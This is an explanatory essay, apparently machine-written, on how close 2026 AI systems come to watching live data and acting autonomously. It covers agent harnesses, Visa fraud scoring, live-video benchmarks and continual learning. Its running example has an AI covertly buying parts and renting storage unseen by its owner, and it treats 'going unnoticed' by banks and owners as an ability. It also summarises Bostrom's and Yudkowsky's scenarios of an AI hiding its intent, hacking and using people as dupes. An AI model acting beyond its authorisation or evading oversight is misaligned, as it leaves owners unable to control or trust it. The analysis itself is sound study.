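# Could a machine-learning system watch the world and act in it on its own? The idea compared with what systems can do in 2026

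## What would such a system have to be able to do?

An autonomous machine-learning system, in the strong sense, is a computer program that takes in large amounts of live data, interprets them, and carries out plans of many steps in the world without a person directing each step. Engineers train such a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, which is what makes it machine learning. Novelists, television writers and philosophers have described complete systems of this kind. Companies sell many of the parts as separate products, but how close those parts come to a complete system is an open question.

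As a small, harmless example, suppose a program follows the positions of cargo ships, weather forecasts, suppliers' price lists and camera images of a few factory yards. A storm is holding ships outside a port. Two distributors have raised the price of a bearing, and the yard of the factory that makes it looks emptier than it did a month ago. From these facts, none of which means much alone, the program infers that the bearing will soon run short. It buys 500 units from several suppliers, has them delivered to a rented storage room and keeps paying the rent, all without anyone noticing.

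Buyers in manufacturing firms do nearly all of this as part of their job, and the purchase itself is legal. This case is different because nobody asked for the purchase and nobody saw it. An action is unauthorised if the user or owner did not permit it, whether or not it was hidden, and covert if the system hides it or carries it out in a way meant to escape notice. If the program enters the 500 bearings in the accounts and the owner never opens the accounts, the purchase is unauthorised and unnoticed, but not covert.

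### Seven abilities

The purchase draws on seven abilities, and a system can fail at any one of them while the other six work.

| Ability | What the purchase demands | A failure that leaves the other abilities intact |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in data | Receiving positions, forecasts, prices and pictures as they arrive | A camera feed stops for two days and the program works from old pictures |
| Interpreting | Connecting a storm, a price rise and an emptier yard to one coming shortage | The yard is empty because the factory is repaving it |
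| Deciding | Weighing the likely shortage against the cost, and settling on 500 units now | The forecast is right, but the program waits until the price has doubled |
| Acting | Ordering, paying, and arranging delivery and storage | A supplier sells only to registered companies |
| Learning | Using the result of this purchase in the next one | Every storm leads to the same unneeded purchase |
| Staying on course | Holding to the plan through the weeks between order and delivery | The first order drops out of the program's notes and it buys 500 more |
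| Going unnoticed | Raising no alarm at the bank, the suppliers, the warehouse or the owner | The bank's fraud check blocks the card |

A system that can do one of these things may be unable to do the others, partly because engineers often build narrow systems, which are designed for one task. A bank's program for scoring card payments reads an enormous data stream (data that keep arriving and lose value unless processed soon), but it cannot order a bearing. An agent that fills in order forms without a mistake may have no camera feed.

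These abilities are also difficult for different reasons. Interpretation depends largely on whether the system has encountered enough similar cases. Staying on course depends on how small errors accumulate over time, so researchers measure it separately. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Going unnoticed depends almost entirely on how closely banks, suppliers and owners look, rather than on the program.

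*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), records his view that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but also that one strong skill could produce others, since a system good enough at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. A weaker version of this argument applies to the bearings. A program that writes good software could fill a gap in its data by writing its own collector of ship positions, but it would still need a bank to open an account for it. Programming skill leads much more easily to abilities that consist of more programming than to those that depend on other people's consent.

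A system's reliability on a whole task can't be judged from its best ability. Reliability is how often a system succeeds when the same task is repeated, as distinct from whether it can succeed at all. If each of the seven abilities works 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole purchase succeeds in 0.9⁷ of attempts, or about 48%. A system could therefore do well on seven separate tests and still fail at the purchase more often than not. This estimate is probably too low, because failures tend to cluster in the hard cases, and a system that notices a failed step can try again.

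### Recognising and acting

Many familiar machine-learning systems only label their inputs, for example by identifying a truck in a picture or flagging a payment that looks fraudulent. Such a system computes a label yₜ = f(xₜ) from the input xₜ at time t, and that label does not affect the next input, xₜ₊₁. Mislabelling one picture therefore does not change the system's chance of labelling the next one correctly.

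A system that acts must be able to deal with the effects of its own mistakes. Its output is an action aₜ, and its next input depends on that action as well as on everything else happening in the world. If a program orders 5,000 bearings instead of 500, the suppliers run out of stock, a sales manager calls, and the account may be frozen. The program must then continue from that situation.

Even correct actions change the data. When the program buys 500 bearings, stocks fall and prices rise, the same signs from which it inferred a shortage. Unless it allows for its own purchases, it may take these changes as confirmation of the shortage and buy again.

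Researchers can test a system that only recognises pictures on old pictures with known labels. Old data are much less useful for testing a system that acts, because its actions can change what happens next. For example, a record of last year's prices doesn't show what the prices would have been if a trading program had been buying. Researchers therefore have to build a simulation, which will leave some things out, or test the system in the real world, as companies have done in trials where agents run small shops.

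Whether a system only recognises things or also acts depends on the whole arrangement, including the people, and not just on the software. A fraud score is only a number until a bank connects it to a system that blocks payments. From then on, the score affects what customers do next, which changes the data.

### How an agent works

The most general acting systems of 2026 are agents built on language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and often images and sound, to produce the next piece of output from what it has been given. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model processes text, images and sound in small units called tokens, and companies price its use by the token. By itself, a language model only produces output. To make an agent, engineers run the model in a loop with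 tools, which are anything the agent can operate, such as a web browser, an email account, a payment card or a camera feed.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out this loop for Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that writes software on the user's own computer. The same steps would serve for buying bearings:

1. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt. The prompt holds standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on what the agent may do, some facts about its surroundings, and the request itself, such as "keep us supplied with bearings".
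2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software turns the text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns these back into text.
3. The result is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to look up a supplier's stock.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the outcome ("212 in stock") to the end of the prompt.
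5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message in place of a tool call. Control then returns to the user.

The model reaches the supplier's website only through the harness. It writes text that names a tool and specifies how to use it, and the harness runs the tool. Bolin points out that the agent's main output is often the change its tool calls make to its surroundings, and that the closing message is little more than a notice that the work is finished.

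The harness is also a natural place to set limits on the agent. In Codex CLI, it runs the agent's command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, and tells the model when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox does not cover external tools that the user connects, which have to enforce their own limits. So when an agent fails to pay for the bearings, the cause may be the model's lack of ability, but it may also be that the harness provides no payment tool or that the tool blocks the payment.

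Because the model's weights are fixed, anything the agent has learned since it started has to reach the model through the prompt. Codex CLI sends the entire history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt at the hundredth step is 100,000 tokens long, but Codex CLI has by then sent a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens. This total grows with the square of the number of steps. If each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, the provider can cache and reuse the earlier computation, so the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. This saving is easily lost, for example by changing the list of tools partway through.

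The context window also puts a hard limit on length. It is the amount of material a model can have in front of it at one time, and it has to hold both the prompt and the new output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex CLI replaces it with a much shorter stand-in and continues from that, a process called compaction. If the stand-in leaves out the first order of bearings, the agent could repeat the order and end up with a thousand bearings.

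The loop in Codex CLI also starts with a person's request and ends by handing control back to them, whereas the imagined machine starts from its data and reports to nobody. Only a small addition is needed, because a timer or an alarm on the price feed can send the opening message instead of a person.

### Where the idea comes from

In the CBS television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), a computer system called the Machine monitors surveillance cameras and electronic communications for the United States government and predicts violent crimes. At first it does little more than recognise that a crime is coming. It gives its creator the social security number of someone involved, and people have to find out the rest and step in. Over the later seasons it begins to act on its own. It secretly arranges its own move to an undisclosed location, directs the people who work with it, and recruits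 others anonymously.

Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) focuses almost entirely on the system's ability to act. A dying games programmer leaves behind a program that starts when his obituary appears. The program secretly takes over hundreds of companies and uses their resources to recruit people, who do much of the physical work.

Early theoretical writing on AI risk describes a similar process. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person and seeks a way to act in the physical world at a matching speed. It orders custom-made materials over the internet from commercial laboratories, a courier delivers them, and a person who does not know their purpose carries out a step by hand. Yudkowsky put the turnaround at about a week and said the scenario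 was merely one he had thought of. Although the machine's thinking is superhuman, it buys materials in an ordinary way that resembles the purchase of the bearings.

Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* has more stages. A system improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open. During the secret stage, according to an older version of the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom*, it breaks into computer systems and uses "online humans as paid dupes". Its abilities, which include strategy, hacking, social manipulation and making money, count as "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. The bearing buyer would need only the skills of an average purchasing clerk, but one program would have to have all of them and keep using them for weeks.

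Bostrom's critics questioned the link between thinking and doing. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He argued that human ancestors had gone through a much larger increase in brain size before modern humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. Whether or not he is right about prehistory, his objection fits the table of abilities, because getting better at interpreting and deciding does not give a system the means to act, such as a bank account.

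Another objection is that such stories depend on many details, and each one makes the story less likely. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, accepts this, but answers in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that the better case rests on many alternative paths, any one of which would be enough. Ten independent paths with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The bearing buyer has alternatives too, since it can try another supplier, warehouse or week. But paths that share a weak point are not independent. If no bank will take the program as a customer, every path that needs a bank account fails.

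### Three meanings of "plausible"

People who ask whether such a machine is plausible may be asking whether it is physically possible, whether present methods could produce it, or whether anyone is likely to build it and let it run. Much of the quarrel over Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came from confusing these questions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett granted that a machine with human-like comprehension and agency was "possible in principle" but thought it at least 50 years away. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence in the foreseeable future. Both were largely discussing present methods and dates. Bostrom mainly argued about what would follow if such a machine existed, and he left the date open.

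Few would dispute that the bearing buyer is physically possible, since people and existing machines already perform every step of the purchase. Tests and trials have to establish whether present methods are good enough, and the answer can change within months as new models appear. The answer should also include how often the system succeeds, because a system that completes the purchase once in twenty attempts and one that completes it nineteen times in twenty are both, in some sense, able to do it.

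Whether anyone will build such a system and let it run depends on costs, contracts, laws and habits. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, two readers assumed for the sake of argument that a program could trade. One worried about a program that could only place buy and sell orders, but did it so well that it gathered a large share of the world's wealth. The other replied that before this happened, society would close the electronic markets and make people sign for their shares in person.

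The bearing buyer is too small to provoke such a drastic response, but its secrecy makes it harder to say whether its purchases are "allowed", because nobody gives permission for a purchase they don't know about. The purchase goes ahead if the people who could stop it have given the program an account and a card for some other purpose and don't check how it uses them. An owner may well also allow a system to run before it can do the job, and end up with a storage room full of the wrong bearings.

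## Can a machine follow large amounts of live data and make sense of them?

To buy the bearings, a system must first take in data and interpret them. Narrow systems have done both since the 1990s, and the best documented ones estimate how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent.

### Scoring a card payment

When a customer pays by card, the card network Visa carries the request from the shop's side to the bank that issued the card. Visa's own networks processed 257.5 billion payments in the year to September 2025, according to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The total was 329 billion including payments with Visa cards that other networks handled. The quarterly counts for payments on Visa's own networks in the following year, the last of which appeared in dpa-AFX's *Visa Q4 Profit Rises* (2026), add up to about 282 billion, an average of nearly 9,000 a second.

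A payment goes through these steps:

1. The shop's terminal or website sends a request. Hundreds of pieces of data travel with it over Visa's network, as PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* describes.
2. A model compares the request with what it has on record. Visa's *AI fraud detection* lists some of the checks: whether the customer has a consistent history, whether purchases are following one another unusually fast, whether the location fits, and whether the device is familiar. Visa's main scoring model covers more than 500 such attributes and two years of the account's history, according to Visa (2024).
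3. The model reduces all of this to one number, typically between 0 for low risk and 99 for high risk.
4. Visa passes the number to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves the payment, declines it, or flags it for a follow-up with the customer.

Visa says the examination takes about one millisecond. According to Dark Reading's *A Peek Into Visa's AI Tools Against Fraud*, the system has 300 milliseconds to reach a decision. Visa says the system can handle 65,000 payments a second, about seven times the average load.

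No person could take part in a decision that fast, so people decide beforehand what should happen at each level of risk. IT Brew's *How Visa uses AI to protect digital payments* (2023) reports that some banks let an alert pass to avoid annoying the customer, while others send a text message or refuse the payment. Visa makes the decision itself only when the bank's systems are unavailable.

Shops can use a separate Visa product, Decision Manager, to screen their own orders. It screened 3.2 billion payments in 2023 and resolved 98.7% of them automatically, which left about 42 million for people to review. The 98.7% figure doesn't measure how often the automatic decisions were right.

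Visa keeps most details of its working models private, but its research department has described a newer model for the same kind of data in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025). Payments from billions of cards arrive mixed together in one raw stream, which the researchers' software sorts into one sequence per card. Each sequence begins with facts that stay the same, such as the issuing bank, followed by the card's payments in chronological order.

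For each payment, the model predicts how the network will respond (with an approval or a refusal, for example) and what the card's next payment will look like. This resembles the way a language model learns to predict the next token, but a language model usually has a vocabulary of less than a million tokens, while Visa has more than 150 million merchants. Scoring every merchant at every step would take too much memory, so during training the software compares the correct merchant with only a sample of wrong ones.

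The model predicts an amount of money as a range instead of a single figure, using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ on a logarithmic scale. Suppose it predicts a payment of about $20 from a card's history, with σ = 1. A payment of $54 is then one standard deviation above the mean, which is unremarkable. A payment of $2,000 is ln(2,000/20) = 4.6 standard deviations above it, and the model gives a payment at least that large a probability of about two in a million. The payment may still be genuine, because people sometimes make unusually large purchases. In Visa's tests, the model's score for detecting abnormal behaviour was 111% higher than that of the systems then in use.

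Payment data suit this method unusually well. Every payment arrives in the same format, the system has to answer the same question about each one, and a cardholder's complaint often shows within weeks if the answer was wrong. The storm, the price rise and the emptier yard have no common format, and nobody has a comparably large record of past bearing shortages to train a system on.

### Rare events and false alarms

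Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at this volume. If a system checks 300 billion payments a year, a round number between Visa's two counts, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 300 million false alarms a year, or more than 800,000 a day. At five minutes each, checking those alarms would take 25 million hours a year, the work of about 12,500 full-time reviewers.

Most of the alarms may also be false, because fraud is so rare. Let b be the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds that the system catches, and f the share of honest payments that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

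b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Dark Reading put fraud at about 7 cents per $100. If the same share of payments by number is fraudulent, b is 0.07%, or 210 million frauds a year. A system that catches 90% of them and handles 99.9% of honest payments correctly raises 189 million true alarms and 300 million false ones, so only 39% of its alarms are real. Fraudulent payments are probably larger than average, which would make fraud rarer by number and reduce the share of real alarms further.

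A bank can reduce false alarms by acting only on higher scores, but then it misses more fraud. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% and the system still caught 90% of frauds, 86% of alarms would be real. How high a score the bank should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrongly refused payment is often only a nuisance. PaymentsJournal cites a study in which 51% of cardholders who had experienced one simply used another card.

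The bearing buyer's false alarms would cost more, because each one would lead it to buy a large batch of unneeded parts. If the program checked 10,000 products a day for coming shortages, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lead to about ten needless purchases daily. It would need either a much lower error rate than a fraud filter or a second, more careful check before buying.

### How video and sound become tokens

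A program meant to notice anything important, not just fraud, has to handle data that no engineer has arranged in columns. Language models that accept pictures and sound are the most general systems for this. For video, software picks out still frames, often one per second, and divides each into small squares. A neural network converts the squares into lists of numbers, which the language model processes as tokens, just as it does pieces of words. For sound, software cuts the recording into very short slices, measures the strength of each pitch in each slice, and converts the measurements into tokens too.

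Some of the information in a video never reaches the model, which may be why the model misses a detail. At one frame per second, a hand that takes a box off a shelf in half a second may not appear in any frame. If the software allots few tokens to each frame, small details such as the number on a shipping container can be lost.

Using a general model on a live feed is also different from asking it about a stored clip. With a clip, the question tells the model what to look for, and the model can go through the whole clip before it answers. On a live feed, the model can't see what happens next, and it must decide at every moment whether anything deserves a response. A model that correctly answers "did a lorry leave the yard?" every time someone asks might still be useless as a night watchman, because a watchman has to report the lorry without being asked.

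False alarms are also a problem. A model that decides once per second whether to speak makes 86,400 decisions a day for each camera. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 false alarms a day, in a yard where perhaps two interesting things happen in a week.

*OmniPro* (2026) surveys several ways engineers have tried to make a model respond at the right time. Some train the model to produce a special "silence" token at each step until there is something to report. Others attach a small classifier that only decides whether to respond, and leave the wording to the main model. A few systems respond to a signal such as a sudden change of scene. *Beyond Answering* (2026) lists two commercial products, Google's Gemini Live and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni, among the systems that can already watch for something the user has specified and wait to respond until it happens.

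### Tests on live video

*OmniPro* is a benchmark of this ability, published in May 2026 by researchers at Renmin University and Tencent. It has 2,700 tasks based on 1,262 videos, which average about three minutes. Each task starts with a standing instruction, such as counting the players on the field every time the referee blows the whistle. In 84% of the tasks, the model needs the sound as well as the picture.

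The researchers tested most of the models in an easier mode, in which software queries the model twice for each event, a few seconds before it and just after. The model gets credit only if both answers are right, so one that always reports an event scores zero. In the harder mode, the model receives the video frame by frame and must respond without being prompted, within three seconds of the event. This mode's score, F1, combines the share of events the model caught with the share of its responses that were correct. A model that catches 8 of 10 events but responds 20 times has shares of 0.8 and 0.4, which give an F1 of 0.53.

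For events late in a video, the 11 models tested kept on average only 37% of the performance they had shown early on. The average first event came after 54 seconds and the average last one after 126, so the models lost most of their ability within minutes, whereas the bearing buyer has to notice that a yard has emptied over a month. The models were weakest at recognising sounds other than speech. However, most of them were small and freely downloadable. The only commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, was tested in the easier mode, and only three models were tested in the harder one. The result is therefore a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, though any system for continuous watching would have to overcome this steep decline.

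*SVUBench* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark published in November, has 12,131 questions and nearly 63,000 points at which a model should answer. Some of its videos run for more than half an hour. In one mode, the model receives its task partway through the video. It must list the relevant events that have already happened, with their times, and keep the answer up to date. An owner who asks in the afternoon how many lorries have left since the morning is setting the same kind of task.

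The scoring rule in SVUBench penalises both slowness and chatter. For each event there is a window in which an answer counts, and the credit for a correct answer given t seconds after the window opens is 10^(−t/τ), where τ depends mainly on how long the event lasts. If τ is ten seconds, an answer after three seconds earns half the credit and an answer after ten seconds earns a tenth. The total score is

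100 × 2 × (sum of credits) / (number of events + number of responses).

A model scores 100 if it catches all ten events in a ten-minute video immediately and otherwise stays silent. If it catches the same events but responds every second, it gives 600 responses and scores 3.3, almost as low as a model that never responds.

Even in July 2026, *GuideMe* (2026) called it a largely open challenge to use these models as assistants that observe, reason and respond within a continuous video stream. Some of the difficulty comes from the harness, the software around the model, rather than the model itself. *BLIP-Live* (2026), from Salesforce's research department, gave models built for stored clips a sliding window of recent frames, a running memory of the interaction, and a fixed response format. This combination consistently worked best. After further training on 780,000 examples of when to speak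 and what to say, one of the resulting models beat the earlier baselines by up to 44% and outperformed several commercial systems. A model that fails at live watching may therefore already have much of the necessary ability but lack a suitable harness.

### What an hour of camera footage costs

The cost of having a general model watch a camera for an hour is

frames per second × tokens per frame × 3,600 × price per token.

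Suppose the software sends one frame per second, each frame becomes 250 tokens, and a million tokens of input cost $0.50. These are round numbers, of the same order as those Google published for its cheaper Gemini models in 2025. An hour of video is then 900,000 tokens and costs 45 cents, so running one camera for all 8,760 hours of a year costs about $3,900. That is much less than a night watchman's wages, and a company could easily pay for ten cameras. A million cameras would cost $3.9 billion a year, which only a large government or one of the biggest companies could consider.

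This estimate assumes that the model processes each frame once, but detecting a change usually requires earlier frames too. If the harness sends the last 60 frames again every second, the cost rises sixtyfold, to $27 an hour. The caching that keeps an agent's costs down doesn't help much here, because a sliding window drops its oldest frame each time and so changes the start of the prompt. Streaming models avoid this repetition by keeping their earlier computations and adding each new frame to them, but the frames still fill the context window. At 250 tokens per second, a window of one million tokens is full after 67 minutes, and the system then has to discard or summarise earlier frames.

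Putting a cheap, narrow filter in front of the general model greatly reduces the cost. The filter may be a motion detector or a small network that recognises lorries, and it can run on a chip inside the camera. If it passes on 1% of the seconds of footage, the general model's cost drops to $39 per camera per year. The filter adds $20 a year, for a total of $59.

| Arrangement | One camera for a year | A million cameras for a year |
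|---|---|---|
| The general model processes one frame every second | $3,900 | $3.9 billion |
| A filter costing $20 a year passes on 1% of the seconds | $59 | $59 million |
| The general model processes one picture a day | 5 cents | $46,000 |

Researchers have built similar divisions of labour into the models. In *Em-Garde* (2026), a language model converts the user's request once, at the start, into a set of specific things to look for. A lightweight model then matches these against the video as it arrives. Many two-stage systems are slow to respond because, as *Proact-VL* (2026) points out, the large network tends to give a long, slow answer once the small one has been triggered. That rules out live commentary, but a ten-second delay makes no difference when ordering bearings.

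A filter also reduces false alarms. If it passes on 864 of the day's 86,400 seconds and the general model wrongly confirms 1% of those, about nine false alarms a day remain instead of 86. However, both stages can miss events. If the filter catches 90% of the important events and the general model recognises 90% of those, the system catches only 81% overall. Improving the general model cannot recover the events the filter discarded.

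More seriously, someone has to decide in advance what the filter should let through. A motion detector is the wrong choice for the factory yard, because the sign of a shortage there is declining activity. One picture a day would show the decline, for about 5 cents a year. Much of the expense of watching everything comes from not knowing beforehand which facts will matter, and a program that chooses well which cameras to check and when can save most of it.

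### Simple pictures, occasional mistakes

None of this helps if the general model misreads the pictures that reach it. On ordinary images, the best models are now right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they are still wrong. Its benchmark, which Google published in November, has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

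The researchers began with questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. They then arranged the benchmark in families of four closely related questions. The five best of the 18 models tested answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every question at least once. But their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as passed only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four questions. Their scores on this measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

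The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were spread evenly. Four tries at four questions make 16 answers, and at 97% each, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster in certain pictures. If a program that watches a yard asks the model about the same picture twice, the second answer will catch fewer mistakes than it would if they were spread evenly. A second picture, taken from another angle or an hour later, is likely to help more.

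Because the researchers selected questions that a model had answered wrongly, the error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of pictures. But the questions are about single, clear images, while a yard camera's view can also be obscured by rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested, so the problem isn't limited to Google's selection.

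A 3% error rate is small for a person who asks an occasional question and can look at the picture. A program that draws conclusions from a thousand pictures a day, with no one checking, misreads about 30 of them. Whether these errors do any damage depends on whether the program acts on single pictures or waits until several support the same conclusion.

### Joining many sources

The bearing buyer gets its advantage from combining the storm, the price rise and the emptier yard. Together, such signs are strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent signs that each appear by chance in one week out of ten will all appear together in only one week out of a thousand. But a storm can both delay ships and raise prices, and then two of the signs should count as one piece of evidence.

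With many sources, some will also seem connected when they are not. A program that follows 1,000 data streams can compare 499,500 pairs of them. If only 1% of unrelated pairs happen to move together over a given month, it will find about 5,000 meaningless connections. A person who knows the trade discards most of these at once, because the price of coffee, for example, has no reason to affect the supply of bearings. Language models have learned a lot of this background knowledge from text, so they are better suited to sorting the connections than a purely statistical program. The live-video benchmarks do not test this skill, since they require a model at most to combine the picture and sound of a single video.

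Governments have built the largest systems that are meant to join sources in this way. Sentient, a programme of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the United States' spy satellites, is among the known systems most similar to the imagined machine. The journalist Sarah Scoles described it in The Verge in 2019, partly from declassified documents. According to the agency, Sentient takes in large volumes of data, learns what is normal, detects anything unusual and helps to forecast what an adversary may do next. It also helps to decide where satellites should look, so it acts at least to the extent that its findings affect what data it receives next. The agency gave no examples of its results, and the published material did not make clear how often a person has to approve a change in where a satellite points.

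More is public about the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds on one map, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. People then confirm what each object is and decide whether to strike it. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software, and below 30% for the software in snow. These figures predate today's best models and cover only the narrow task of image recognition, which was limited by the data the sensors provided.

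In the same report, an officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. A person still makes every decision, but the software determines what that person looks at and in what order. The more sources a system combines, the harder it is to check its conclusion against the original data in the time available.

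### Having the data and understanding them

A system needs access to live data, which better interpretation cannot provide. Visa can follow billions of cards because the payments pass through its network. A university with an equally good model would have no payments to score. Sentient and Maven depend on satellites, drones and legal powers that a private company lacks. The fictional Machine in *Person of Interest* could watch everyone only because the government had connected it to the cameras.

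Most of the data needed for the bearings are available. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and companies collect and sell this information. Public weather services publish free forecasts. Suppliers put prices on their websites, although some forbid automated collection or show their real prices only to registered customers. The factory yard is the hardest to observe, because the cameras there belong to the factory. A program with a budget could buy satellite pictures instead, and a few a month would be enough to show a slow change such as the yard emptying.

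Access to a data feed can also end at any time for reasons unrelated to the model. A supplier may change its terms, a data company may double its price, or a regulator may forbid a previously legal use. A program that relies on the feed then has to detect that it has stopped, and not treat the missing data as a sign of low activity, such as fewer ships at a port.

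## Does it learn from what happens while it runs?

A program with good data can still make the same mistake every month. Suppose it predicts a shortage after a storm and buys 500 bearings, but the shortage never comes. An adaptive program would respond differently to the next storm, and engineers have four ways to make a program adaptive.

| Way of adapting | What changes | Effect of the needless purchase |
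|---|---|---|
| Keeping events in the context window | The prompt | The purchase and the unchanged prices are still in front of the model when the next storm comes |
| Writing notes | Files outside the model | The program records that short storms don't cause shortages, and reads this before it buys again |
| Updating the weights in use | The current model's weights | The same weather leads to a slightly lower estimate of a shortage |
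| Retraining by the developer | The next version's weights | The developer may add the case to its training data and release a new model months later |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents build on earlier work, covers all of these with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness keeps outside the weights, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In today's leading agents, only s changes during use, and the developers change θ only between versions. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have built-in routines that save memories and reusable written procedures, and the agent chooses some of what to keep. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes models with an "Active Memory" that carries details from one conversation to the next.

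### Learning from each new example

The simplest way to learn from a data stream is to adjust the weights a little after every example:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the latest example.

The gradient shows how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Subtracting it from the weights moves each one in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model with a single weight, w, forecasts shipping delays by multiplying the length of a storm in days by w. If w is 2, it forecasts a six-day delay after a three-day storm, but the ships arrive nine days late. If error is measured as half the squared difference, the gradient is 3 × (6 − 9) = −9. A step size of 0.05 then gives a new weight of 2 − 0.05 × (−9) = 2.45, so the next forecast for such a storm is 7.35 days. After ten storms like this one, the model forecasts almost exactly nine days without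 being told what changed at the port.

The same rule can also overwrite what the model learned earlier. If those ten storms all hit one port, while delays at a second port are still six days, the model now forecasts nine days for both. Its forecast for the second port was correct and is now wrong, although nothing there has changed. With a step size of 0.005, the error at the second port would be smaller, but the forecast after ten storms would be 7.1 days, which is wrong for both ports.

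Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting and first showed it in small neural networks in 1989. A language model has billions of weights instead of one, but each weight contributes to many skills, so training on new material can still damage old skills.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Engineers can mix old examples with the new ones, limit changes in the weights that matter most for earlier skills, or add capacity. In the shipping case, old examples alone would not help. No single weight can be right for both ports, so the model needs a second one.

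### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Forgetting is one reason not to update a model's weights while people are using it. Another is that strangers supply much of the data. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, so it isn't clear how much Tay had learned.

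Similarly, a distributor who noticed that the bearing buyer orders after every price rise could raise prices briefly to sell off old stock. If the program stored the resulting false lesson as a note, its owner could find and delete it, but a lesson spread over billions of weights is much harder to find and remove.

Updating the weights also makes earlier tests less useful. Before a company relies on a model, people measure its abilities, look for dangerous behaviour and check that it works with other software, but the results apply only to the exact weights they tested. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), losing this certification is the main drawback of learning in service, ahead of computing time. If a million customers each had a model that learned from them, the developer would have a million models to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk,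 argues that many safety techniques for evaluating models and shaping their behaviour assume a single model that doesn't change.

### Why narrow systems can learn more often

Companies retrain many narrow systems frequently, because otherwise the systems' accuracy falls as the world changes. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set got worse over time. Usually, a schedule or a drop in accuracy starts a training run. The company then compares the new version with the one in service and switches only if the new one is better.

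This works well for ranking advertisements, because people either click or don't, usually within seconds, and a large website collects millions of these results a day. Fraud scoring also gets clear results, though more slowly. When a system has one task and one measure of success, a company can quickly find out whether an update has done harm.

Even narrow systems forget, but methods designed to limit forgetting can work well for them. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested several on five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on the older ones, and the machines produced too much data to store it all. These methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining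 on new data and a separate model for each configuration.

The bearing buyer gets far less feedback. It might make ten purchases a year and learn each result weeks later, and the result may be ambiguous. If no shortage follows a storm, the forecast may have been wrong, or a rival factory may have increased its output in time. Ten ambiguous results a year are too few to train a model on, although a person could still learn something from them.

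Some companies are trying a middle course by specialising general models. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory, which has raised $45 million, retrains freely downloadable models on feedback from a customer's own work, such as contract analysis, with people in control of the process. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that the more general a model is, the more it costs to keep it learning.

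### Writing new facts into a language model

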